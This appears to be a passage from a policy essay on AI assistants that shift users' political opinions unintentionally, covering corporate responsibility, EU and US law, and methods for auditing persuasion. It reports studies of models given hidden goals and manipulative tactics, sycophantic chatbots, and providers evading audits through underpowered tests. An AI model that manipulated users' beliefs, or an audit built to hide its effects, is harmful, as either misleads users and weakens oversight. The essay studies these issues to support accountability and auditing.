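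A study of one model doesn't prove that another has the same problem. A landlord who hears that boilers of the same make as theirs have leaked in other buildings doesn't yet know that theirs is leaking, but has to check. In the same way, the strike study gives a rival of OpenAI a reason to find out how its own assistant affects readers, and the company can no longer plead ignorance if it decides not to.

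Once the company has measured a lean in its own model, it has to choose whether to keep it. In Hilbert's terms, the company has moved from negligence to knowledge, but not to purpose. It may have good reasons to wait. Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable effect from newer models that were behaving naturally, so a company might reasonably want to test whether its lean changes anyone's opinion before trying to remove it. Trying to remove the lean can also fail or make the assistant less helpful. But the company should be able to give its reasons for waiting, and those reasons become less convincing as the remedies require fewer resources.

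Blaming companies more for a lean they have measured gives them another reason not to measure. The best response is to treat a deliberate failure to check as no better than finding the lean and ignoring it, at least once the risk is public knowledge, so that companies can't reduce their blame by staying ignorant.

### Whether removing a lean is political too

A company might object that it can't remove a lean without choosing a political position. There is no agreed neutral account of the Seattle strike, so someone at the company would have to decide how much sympathy the model should show for the strikers. On this view, leaving the model as training on web text made it would be more honest than having a few employees adjust the opinions of millions of people.

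The objection is right that deliberate influence needs more justification than accidental influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man on a crowded underground train. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, every summary emphasizes some things over others, but that doesn't entitle a company to choose the emphasis that suits its politics.

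Leaving a model alone after learning that it leans to one side isn't neutral. The company's staff chose which web pages to use and how to filter them, and they are now choosing to keep the result. Changing the model and leaving it alone are both political in the sense that they affect people's opinions, so the company needs a way of deciding between them that people on either side could accept.

A company can look for a lean by comparing how the assistant treats opposing sides, as Phan and colleagues did, instead of picking a correct level of sympathy for each. If the assistant gives strikers' reasons in their own words but describes employers only through their critics, the company can fix that without deciding who was right. It still has to judge which cases are comparable, and it shouldn't invent a balance where the evidence clearly favours one side, as on whether the climate is warming.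 These judgements will sometimes be controversial, but the company can publish them so that critics can dispute them, which they can't do with a lean the company has never described.

### What users and deployers owe

Providers shouldn't have to answer for everything. Somebody who asks for a one-sided case for strikes and gets it can't fairly complain that it is unbalanced, and Hilbert would shift responsibility towards users who get around reasonable safeguards. Adults also have some duty to check what they read, especially before voting. It would be insulting to treat every change of mind as something a company did to its users. The encyclopedia entry warns against assuming that people who make choices we dislike must be victims of manipulation.

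The argument that users are responsible for their own opinions is strongest when they can see what is influencing them. A person can discount a newspaper's known politics, but most people never see how an assistant answers someone else. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* cites a study in which assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and points out that companies design assistants to sound confident and persuasive. It is unfair to make a product sound authoritative and then blame people for trusting it.

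Deployers have more control than users. A company that sells a history tutor to schools decides who will use the model and what instructions it gets, and can test it on the topics in the syllabus. It should take more care than a company that uses the same model to suggest recipes. A deployer that adds a partisan instruction or removes the provider's safeguards takes on most of the responsibility for the result.

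A deployer that changes nothing has less control over the model, because it usually can't retrain it or inspect the training data. What we can expect of the deployer depends on what the provider has disclosed. If the provider knows that its model describes labour disputes unevenly and tells the tutoring company, the tutoring company has to test for this or choose another model. If the provider keeps the finding to itself, it can't reasonably blame the tutoring company for missing the problem.

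## What the law requires companies to answer for

A company may have no legal duty to explain why its assistant is slanted, even if it has a moral one. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute about opinion shifts that nobody intended, so regulators and courts have to use rules written for other problems. Some of these rules depend on what the company intended, and others on how the product affected people, how the company handled a risk, or whether anyone suffered damage.

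A hypothetical provider has an assistant that leans slightly left by default. Its ordinary summaries shift readers' opinions by *d* = 0.14, as GPT-4o's did in the strike experiment. Nobody intended this, but the provider measured the effect a year ago and has not tried to correct it. Under the law as of December 2026, the provider would probably face no penalty unless it had sold the assistant to the American government or advertised it as balanced. It may also soon have to assess the risk if it runs a very large service in the EU.

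### Intent: the American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A partisan lean that a model picks up from web text seems to fall outside this rule, since nobody put it there intentionally. Even a deliberate slant can be acceptable if the vendor is open about it, for example by disclosing the system prompt.

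Our provider knew about the lean for a year, which makes the case harder. In American tort law, people intend a result if they want it or if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. Under that definition, a provider that measured a lean and then trained its next model on the same text would be encoding the lean intentionally.

The order doesn't define "intentionally", but its first example of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The model is evidently Google's Gemini, and Google has said the pictures were a side effect of a deliberate effort to show a range of people. The order therefore seems to cover the unintended results of a choice about ideology. A company that trains a model on ordinary web text may not have made such a choice.

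An agency could still reject the model, because the order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and to prioritise objectivity, and neither requirement mentions intent. But these requirements apply only to models sold to the government. The order advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market, and it gives members of the public no right to sue.

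*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, requires agencies to write the order's principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training or tests, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Asking for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, is optional. Our provider could probably meet the minimum without mentioning what it had measured. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

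The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that an AI system complied. The June draft dropped that qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Many contractors only build products on someone else's model. A contractors' association objected, in CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

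The version that took effect on 19 October drops most of the language about ideology (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time.

This clause fits an accidental slant better than the order does, because the clause depends on effort and test results, not intent. Our provider could be in breach if it has done nothing for a year, especially now that researchers have trained a small model to be much less slanted. It wouldn't have to report the slant, though, because the duty to notify the government covers only changes that increase bias.

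The order's most visible effect so far has been new contract language. The Pentagon issued its own on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the accompanying memo described compliance as mandatory but let buyers adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

### Objective or effect: the EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act can apply even when nobody intended the result. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators added the wording about effect so that the ban would cover unintended distortion. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads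 them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat a technique as purposeful if it is objectively aimed at influencing people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if nobody intended it. An AI system can learn such a technique without anybody's help. Its training data may contain many examples of manipulation, or it may learn to manipulate people because doing so earns it good ratings.

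Sycophancy fits both this description and Klenk's broader definition of manipulation better than a latent lean, which doesn't aim at anything. The guidelines also exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. A provider that had known about a dangerous lean for a year and done nothing couldn't rely on that exemption.

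A lawyer might instead call the lean subliminal, because the ban on subliminal techniques doesn't include the word "purposefully". The guidelines describe subliminal techniques as ones that influence people's decisions or opinions without their awareness. One of the examples is drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A summary that dwells on the strikers' courage and skips the cost to the city might seem to do this. But most of the other examples are things like images that flash by too quickly to see and sounds too quiet to hear, whereas a reader can see every word of a summary.

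The size of the effect is a bigger obstacle. The guidelines require a substantial impact "rather than a minor influence", but *d* = 0.14 is below what researchers conventionally call small. Answering a questionnaire also isn't a decision, though voting would be.

The provider's strongest defence is probably the lack of significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, mentions in particular "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. The best argument against the provider is that a shift that is trivial for one reader could change a close election if millions of people read similar summaries, and under the guidelines, wider harm to society can compound harm to individuals. However, the guidelines mainly judge impairment by the average person affected, who has barely moved here. They also recommend reading the bans narrowly because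 the fines are so high. A lean this small almost certainly doesn't qualify as significant harm.

Long-term sycophancy is a more plausible case. The guidelines discuss a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into exercising dangerously. The ban would cover this even if the provider only wanted to keep people healthy. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent the harm a chatbot does by reinforcing someone's distress over months of conversation. Each exchange may look insignificant, so it is hard to say when the manipulation happened.

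The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. A Future of Privacy Forum review about a year after the ban took effect found that no authority had announced any enforcement. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, so a court could read Article 5 differently. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed some duties for high-risk systems but, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, rolled back nothing already in force and added two new bans to Article 5.

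### Duties to manage a risk

Other European rules require companies to look for risks before anyone complains. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out how to do this. One of the four risks signatories must always consider is harmful manipulation, which the code describes in terms of "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".

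The word "strategic" probably excludes accidents, such as a lean that nobody exploits. Somebody must have a strategy, but it needn't be the provider, because the code covers models that *enable* such distortion. A political party that used an assistant's existing lean to win votes would fit the description.

The code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond those four, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole. An accidental lean might qualify on that basis. But the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which may exclude accidental leans because much smaller models have them too.

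The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, fits unintended shifts better than any other rule here. Very large services must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", whether or not anyone intended them, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for independent audits.

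On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

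It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many answers, including most summaries of a strike in 1919, don't need a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the search function from the rest. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also think the duty to examine how the service works could extend to the model's training data. If they are wrong, the law could cover a slanted summary of the strike when ChatGPT searches the web for it, but not the same summary when ChatGPT answers without searching.

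Even where the law applies, the provider can argue about whether an effect is "negative". Making a reader slightly more sympathetic to strikers does not obviously harm the reader or civic discourse. A regulator would have a stronger case against a lean that affected people's votes, or against a sycophantic assistant that drove opposing camps further apart. But the provider would still have to assess the risk and explain its conclusion to auditors, so it could no longer keep a year-old measurement to itself without consequences.

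### Damage: product liability and speech

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by their own later updates. Claimants don't have to prove fault. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology is too complicated for the claimant to prove one. These provisions address two of Hilbert's complaints about existing law, that outsiders can't see inside a model and that some problems appear only after release.

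The Directive doesn't compensate our readers for coming to think better of strikes, however, because it covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

American product liability also starts from an injury. Hilbert traces the law from a defective car wheel in 1916 to an exploding Coca-Cola bottle in 1944, a power saw in 1983, and then software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of them go ahead and declined, at that stage,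 to rule that the chatbot's answers were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed that decision.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway accepted product claims about defects in the app, but not about the "ideas or expressions within the app". Missing age checks are a defect in the app, while a summary that is too kind to strikers looks much more like an idea. The ruling was therefore narrower than Hilbert suggests in citing it as a case where a court treated an entire chatbot as a product.

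American courts have long refused to treat ideas as defective products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that product liability didn't extend to the ideas in a book. Since they couldn't recover damages from the publisher, a reader whose view of labour history has shifted slightly has little hope of succeeding with a similar claim.

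Companies may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Hilbert describes two cases that narrow it. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a judge held that the law protects publishing decisions but not design decisions, and a jury then awarded damages against Meta and Google over their social media products. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court decided that an algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't apply. Courts still disagree about this. An assistant's answer is even harder to describe as someone else's post, because the provider's own model wrote it.

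But the argument that defeats one defence, that an assistant's answers are the company's own expression, also helps the company claim First Amendment protection. Hilbert sets out a possible reply from Austin and Levy, who argue that something is speech only if the speaker knows at the time what they are saying. An AI company doesn't know what its model will tell a particular user. This reply fits a case about an unintended lean especially well, because a company that calls the lean an accident can't easily call it an editorial message too. Others respond that users have a right to receive information whether or not the company meant to say it.

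Even if a court accepted a changed opinion as an injury, individual readers couldn't show that the summary caused theirs. American civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose half of Wikipedia's readers approve of strikes. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of *d* = 0.14 would raise that to about 56% among the assistant's readers. Assuming the summary turned nobody against strikes, about 6 of every 56 who approve, or roughly one in ten, would do so because of the summary.

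### Broken promises

American consumer law can apply even when no one can show an injury. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone. Every state has a similar law, which its attorney general can enforce, and many of these laws let customers sue to recover lost money.

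If our provider advertised its assistant as politically balanced while its own test showed that readers moved left, a customer could claim they didn't get what they paid for. Courts know how to measure the loss, which would be part of a subscription fee, and wouldn't have to put a price on an opinion. The provider might answer that "balanced" is too vague to be a factual claim. It would have more trouble defending itself if it had published a high score on a test of whether the assistant helps both sides without disclosing the effect on readers, because even an accurate statement can be deceptive if it tells only part of the truth.

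This route covers only companies that have made a promise. A provider that never mentions politics faces little legal risk from it, so the law may punish companies that commit to political balance more than companies that don't care about it.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other companies that sycophantic and delusional answers might break their states' laws, and asked for independent audits. Their letter focused mainly on harm to children and people with mental illness, not politics, but it makes it harder for the companies to claim later that they could not have foreseen the risk.

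### The same lean under each rule

| Rule | What it depends on | Position of a provider with a known lean of *d* = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| US order on federal purchases | Intentionally encoding an ideological judgment | Probably not in breach, though an agency could refuse to buy |
| GSA contract clause | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective | Possibly in breach after a year of doing nothing |
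| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative technique, material distortion and significant harm | Almost certainly not covered |
| EU code of practice | "Strategic" distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Probably not covered |
| Digital Services Act | Foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse or elections | If designated, must assess the risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, property damage or lost data | Not liable |
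| US product liability | Injury from a defective product | Not liable |
| US consumer-deception law | A misleading claim that matters to buyers | Exposed if it advertised balance |

The provider has known about the effect for a year, but this changes little about its legal position. It loses some excuses, such as the exemption for incidental manipulation in the Commission's guidelines. It would also lose the Product Liability Directive's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. But the claims against it fail anyway, because the effect is too small or isn't a kind of harm that the law recognises.

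Lawmakers could change that by making slant itself unlawful. There is a serious argument against doing so.

### When the state decides what counts as slant

To penalise a slant, a government has to decide what an unslanted answer looks like, and it can use that power to impose its own slant. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a company that removes an accidental slant to comply with them deliberately adopts the government's.

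The American order shows how this could happen in a democracy. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that a model may wrongly incorporate. Whether systemic racism exists is one of the questions that most divide Americans. The order's three examples of biased models are all complaints that conservatives make, and none concerns a model that leans right. According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, the Biden administration emphasised equity and protection against unlawful discrimination, and Trump takes the opposite view. A company that retrained its model to please one administration might have to reverse the change for the next.

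Officials can use consumer law in the same way. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, cited the state's law on deceptive practices when he demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. That ranking is an opinion. If an attorney general can treat an opinion as deception, he can put pressure on any company whose assistant offends him.

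The Supreme Court has been hostile to this kind of regulation. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The majority wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" what it thinks biased. The case wasn't about chatbots, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that companies might have weaker protection when they leave such choices to AI. But a law that dictated how sympathetic a chatbot should be to strikers would clearly risk being struck down. The government has more freedom over what it buys, which may be why the order applies only to purchases. Even so, a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions of its model may give everyone the one the government prefers.

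The objection has merit even if the regulator is fair. A company that faces fines for slanted answers can protect itself by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all, as Google's Gemma did throughout Timoneda's test on abortion. Users would then lose a lot of accurate and useful information to avoid an opinion shift of a seventh of a standard deviation.

One reply is that the law can require companies to test their assistants for slant and publish the results, without prescribing what the assistants should say. A government can make carmakers publish fuel consumption figures without deciding how much fuel a car ought to use. Such a law would have required our provider to disclose its measurement a year ago. The provider could then have removed the slant, defended it or argued that it was harmless, and its customers could have judged its response.

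Disclosure avoids the worst of the problem, but it isn't neutral either, because somebody has to choose the questions. A test that compares capitalism with socialism will find different slants from one that compares Christianity with Islam. American courts also limit what the state can force a company to say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought this forced them to express views on controversial subjects. A duty to report whether an assistant is "biased" could fail for the same reason. Courts would be more likely to uphold a duty to report facts, such as how many readers took part in a test, what they read and how their answers changed.

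Testing can also turn into control when the tester can punish the company. The GSA may test models for bias and for "other factors determined by the Government", and it can suspend a model at any time, so a contractor has good reason to guess what officials want to hear. The DSA also goes beyond disclosure, because the Commission can fine a company if it considers the company's efforts to reduce a risk inadequate. An official who disliked an assistant's politics could misuse either power.

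A safer law would let companies choose their own tests, require them to publish the methods and results, and give outside researchers enough access to run other tests. It would penalise a company for failing to test or misreporting the results, but not for the results themselves. This law wouldn't force our provider to remove its lean. But if the provider hid the measurement or lied about it, a court could hold it liable without deciding how sympathetic a summary of the Seattle strike should be.

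## How to audit for persuasion nobody planned

A law that makes companies test for unintended persuasion is only useful if somebody knows how to run the test. The test has to be an outcome audit, which is an experiment on people who use the assistant, because output audits can't show whether the assistant changes anyone's opinion.

Counting manipulative phrases is no substitute for measuring whether people's beliefs change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and others talked to a version that was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. On public policy, the instructed version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared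 with 8.8% for the other, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two changed people's beliefs. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to change beliefs less.

### Setting up the experiment

An auditor might begin by asking people what they think about several issues and how sure they are. A few days later, the auditor randomly assigns each person to discuss one of the issues with the assistant, chat with it about something unrelated, or read about the issue elsewhere. Everyone answers the same questions right afterwards and again several weeks later.

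The audit includes the unrelated chat because people's answers drift between surveys even when nothing has influenced them. The last round of questions shows whether a shift persists. This kind of follow-up is practical. In the experiment behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that took on a party and an opinion, and the researchers invited them back after at least a month.

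The auditor should choose the issues before seeing any results, and should include causes from both the left and the right, which the strike study didn't do.

Participants should use the real product, with its usual system prompt, search and memory, because a model can answer differently through an API. But the company may update the product during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to fix the model version and to watch for people in the control group who use AI on their own. Such use could seriously distort the results of a study that lasts several weeks. If 30% of the control group discuss the issue with the same assistant at home, the measured difference shrinks to about 70% of the real one, and the auditor needs twice as many people to detect it.

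The audit should report the average opinion, the spread of opinions and how certain people are, because a sycophantic assistant may change the spread and the certainty without changing the average.

The guidelines include a template for stating a result that names the people, the comparison and the period, none of which "AI makes people more liberal" specifies. For the strike study, the statement would read roughly, "Among American adults reading about two historical protests, GPT-4o's ordinary summaries moved opinions 0.10 points to the left on a five-point scale, compared with Wikipedia's, immediately after reading."

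### How many people it takes

To compare two groups of equal size, the auditor needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people in each. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real effect. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if there is one. For the strike study's 0.14, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.0196, or about 800 people per group. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

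| Effect size (*d*) | People per group, 5% risk of a false alarm | People per group, 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 200 | 340 |
| 0.14 | 800 | 1,360 |
| 0.07 | 3,200 | 5,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 10,700 |

The last column uses the stricter standard that the guidelines recommend for novel claims. According to the guidelines, when social scientists repeat an experiment, the new effect is typically less than half the size of the original. An auditor who plans for an effect of 0.14 should therefore consider that it could be 0.07, which an audit with 800 people per group would detect only about 29% of the time.

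Asking for opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because the auditor can adjust for each person's starting opinion. If the correlation between people's earlier and later answers is 0.8, the auditor needs 36% as many participants (1 − 0.8²), or about 290 instead of 800 and about 2,300 instead of 6,300.

Cost is unlikely to stop a large provider from running this audit. If each person receives $3 for a 15-minute session, two groups of 800 cost $4,800 and two groups of 6,300 cost about $38,000. Testing ten issues separately would cost ten times as much, which is still affordable for a company that could recruit 10,101 people to test Gemini.

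Testing every release this way would still be difficult, because a provider may update its assistant several times before the follow-up survey is due. More tests also mean more false alarms. If a provider tests 20 releases that have no effect, each at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They suggest combining continuous automated checks with periodic audits and extra reviews after major changes. For persuasion, a provider could run an output audit on every update and an outcome audit on every major release, plus an extra outcome audit whenever the answers change noticeably. It shouldn't wait for the answers to change before running an outcome audit, because a lean that has always been there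 would never trigger one.

A provider that would prefer to find no effect can recruit too few people to detect one. A report of "no significant effect" from 50 people per group, for example, rules out very little. An audit should therefore state in advance the smallest effect it is meant to rule out, then use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude effects of that size or larger. To rule out a shift of 0.14 in either direction, the auditor needs about 870 people per group, assuming the true effect is zero.

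### Movement compared with what?

An assistant can appear to push people left, push them right or have no effect, depending on the comparison. In the strike study, Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and the chatbot's readers 3.57, with higher numbers more liberal. Suppose that people who read nothing would have averaged 3.40, and people who heard from a balanced panel of historians 3.60 (both figures are invented). The chatbot's readers would then be 0.17 points to the left of people who read nothing and 0.10 to the left of Wikipedia's readers, but 0.03 to the right of people who heard the historians.

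Comparing the assistant with nothing, or with an unrelated chat, measures its whole effect, including what people learn from accurate information, but can't show whether the shift is a problem. Wikipedia is a good comparison if people would otherwise have read it, but it may be slanted too. Experts can correct for that slant, but someone has to choose the experts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) includes another comparison, a short video of a human advocate. That comparison is more suitable for a chatbot meant to persuade than for one meant to inform.

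The choice of control may have affected Google DeepMind's results. Its control group read cards that favoured one side. In the health experiment, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Participants who talked to a model given no manipulative instructions were *less* likely to strengthen their initial belief than those who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have looked weaker on health partly because the cards were stronger.

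Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no comparison could be completely neutral. The midpoint between left and right is a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It is also difficult to judge neutrality by consequences, which are uncertain, or by a decision-maker's intent, which nobody can fully know.

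The point about consequences is less of a problem for an auditor, since a large randomised experiment can estimate the average effect quite precisely. But the experiment can't determine which effect should count as zero. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. For example, a model could refuse political questions, present every reasonable view, or give everyone the same answers regardless of what it knows about them. Each approach has a drawback. Refusing withholds useful information, and presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

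An auditor can compare two versions of an assistant without defining perfect neutrality. The most informative audit would compare the assistant with at least an unrelated chat, to show how far people's opinions moved, and a source of information, to help judge whether that movement is a concern. The auditor should choose these comparisons before seeing the results. Otherwise, a provider could pick whichever one makes its assistant look neutral.

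### Considered opinion as a benchmark

*DeliberationBench* uses considered public opinion as the comparison. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then survey them again. People can accept this as a fair way to change minds without first agreeing which way opinions should move.

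Luke Hewitt and two colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans, gave each a group of related proposals, and randomly assigned three-quarters to discuss them with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest chatted with a model about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said afterwards that their views had changed.

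The proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations too, both on American politics (p = 0.02) and on how AI chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). People who talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern. This is encouraging because it suggests that ordinary chatbots move people in roughly the direction that informed discussion would.

But unlike the deliberative polls, the conversations didn't bring people's opinions closer together. On a 0-to-10 scale, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the chatbot conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed with the chatbots. The evidence that chatbots spread opinions out is weak, since the increase in standard deviation wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group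 (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that sycophancy might explain why chatbots didn't reduce polarisation, but they didn't test this.

A correlation is also an easy test to pass. It would be just as high if the chatbots had moved everybody three times as far as deliberation did. A latent lean could produce a high correlation too. If deliberation makes people keener on solar power, a model that praises solar power only because its training text did will move people in the same direction.

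The study found no significant overall differences between the six models on any topic. However, only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each model. By the formula above, a simple comparison of two groups that small has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is about 0.6 or larger. This result is therefore weak evidence that every provider's assistant has the same effect.

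The benchmark has other limits. Experts chose the briefing materials, all the participants were American, and polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concern chatbots themselves, and AI companies have an obvious interest in what people think about that subject. The researchers say it would be especially concerning if a model departed from the deliberative result in a way that benefited its maker.

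They also warn developers against training models to match the benchmark. A model could produce the right shift in opinion by different means, including bad ones. It might also have better information than the citizens, in which case training it to copy their conclusions would make it worse. The benchmark is more useful for finding surprising differences, which somebody should then investigate by reading the conversations.

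### Finding the cause and who knew

Suppose an audit in March finds no shift in opinion, and another in June finds a shift of 0.14. Between the two audits, the provider released a new model, rewrote the system prompt and changed the search tool. If the provider saved the old versions, the auditor can restore them one at a time. An output audit can cheaply show which change made the answers more one-sided, and the auditor can then test whether that change also shifted opinions in a new group of participants. If the provider deleted the old versions, the auditor may never learn which change caused the shift.

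*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a tool for this kind of comparison. In a demonstration, six models answered questions about the 2026 midterm elections using identical search results. With a note in its memory that the user distrusted mainstream media, a model was 6.3 percentage points more likely to cite sources that spread misinformation or conspiracy theories. The note must have caused the difference, because the questions and search results stayed the same. TRACE also logs everything the model receives and which version of the model answered.

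Outsiders can't use TRACE to see ChatGPT's hidden instructions, because TRACE runs models inside an open-source substitute for the commercial product. But OpenAI could run TRACE's comparisons on ChatGPT itself and show an auditor the logs.

After finding the component that caused a shift, the auditor still has to establish what the company intended and knew. That requires a dated history of every prompt change, including who made it, why, and who approved it. Such a history could have shown whether managers at xAI approved the "white genocide" instruction, and whether anybody changed the prompt for America.gov after it contradicted the president. The auditor also needs the company's test results, and a record of who received them and when. If the person in charge of the launch received a report describing the shift a week beforehand, the company knew. If nobody ran a test, the auditor can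 ask why.

Staff may respond to these requirements by writing less down. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors interview employees as well as read meeting notes and decision logs, and that they draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Auditors could also draw adverse conclusions when a company has failed to keep required records.

### Who should run the audit

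Auditors differ in what they can see, what the work costs them and what they stand to gain from the result.

| Auditor | Access | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Everything, including unreleased models | Low, since it already has the product and the staff | May prefer not to find or publish a shift |
| University researchers | Usually only what the public can use | Depends on grants, which can take months | Small, unless they rely on the company for access or funding |
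| A private audit firm | Whatever its contract allows | A fee, usually from the provider | Wants the provider to hire it again |
| A government body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Public money, and experts who are hard to recruit | Officials may want the assistant to favour their side |

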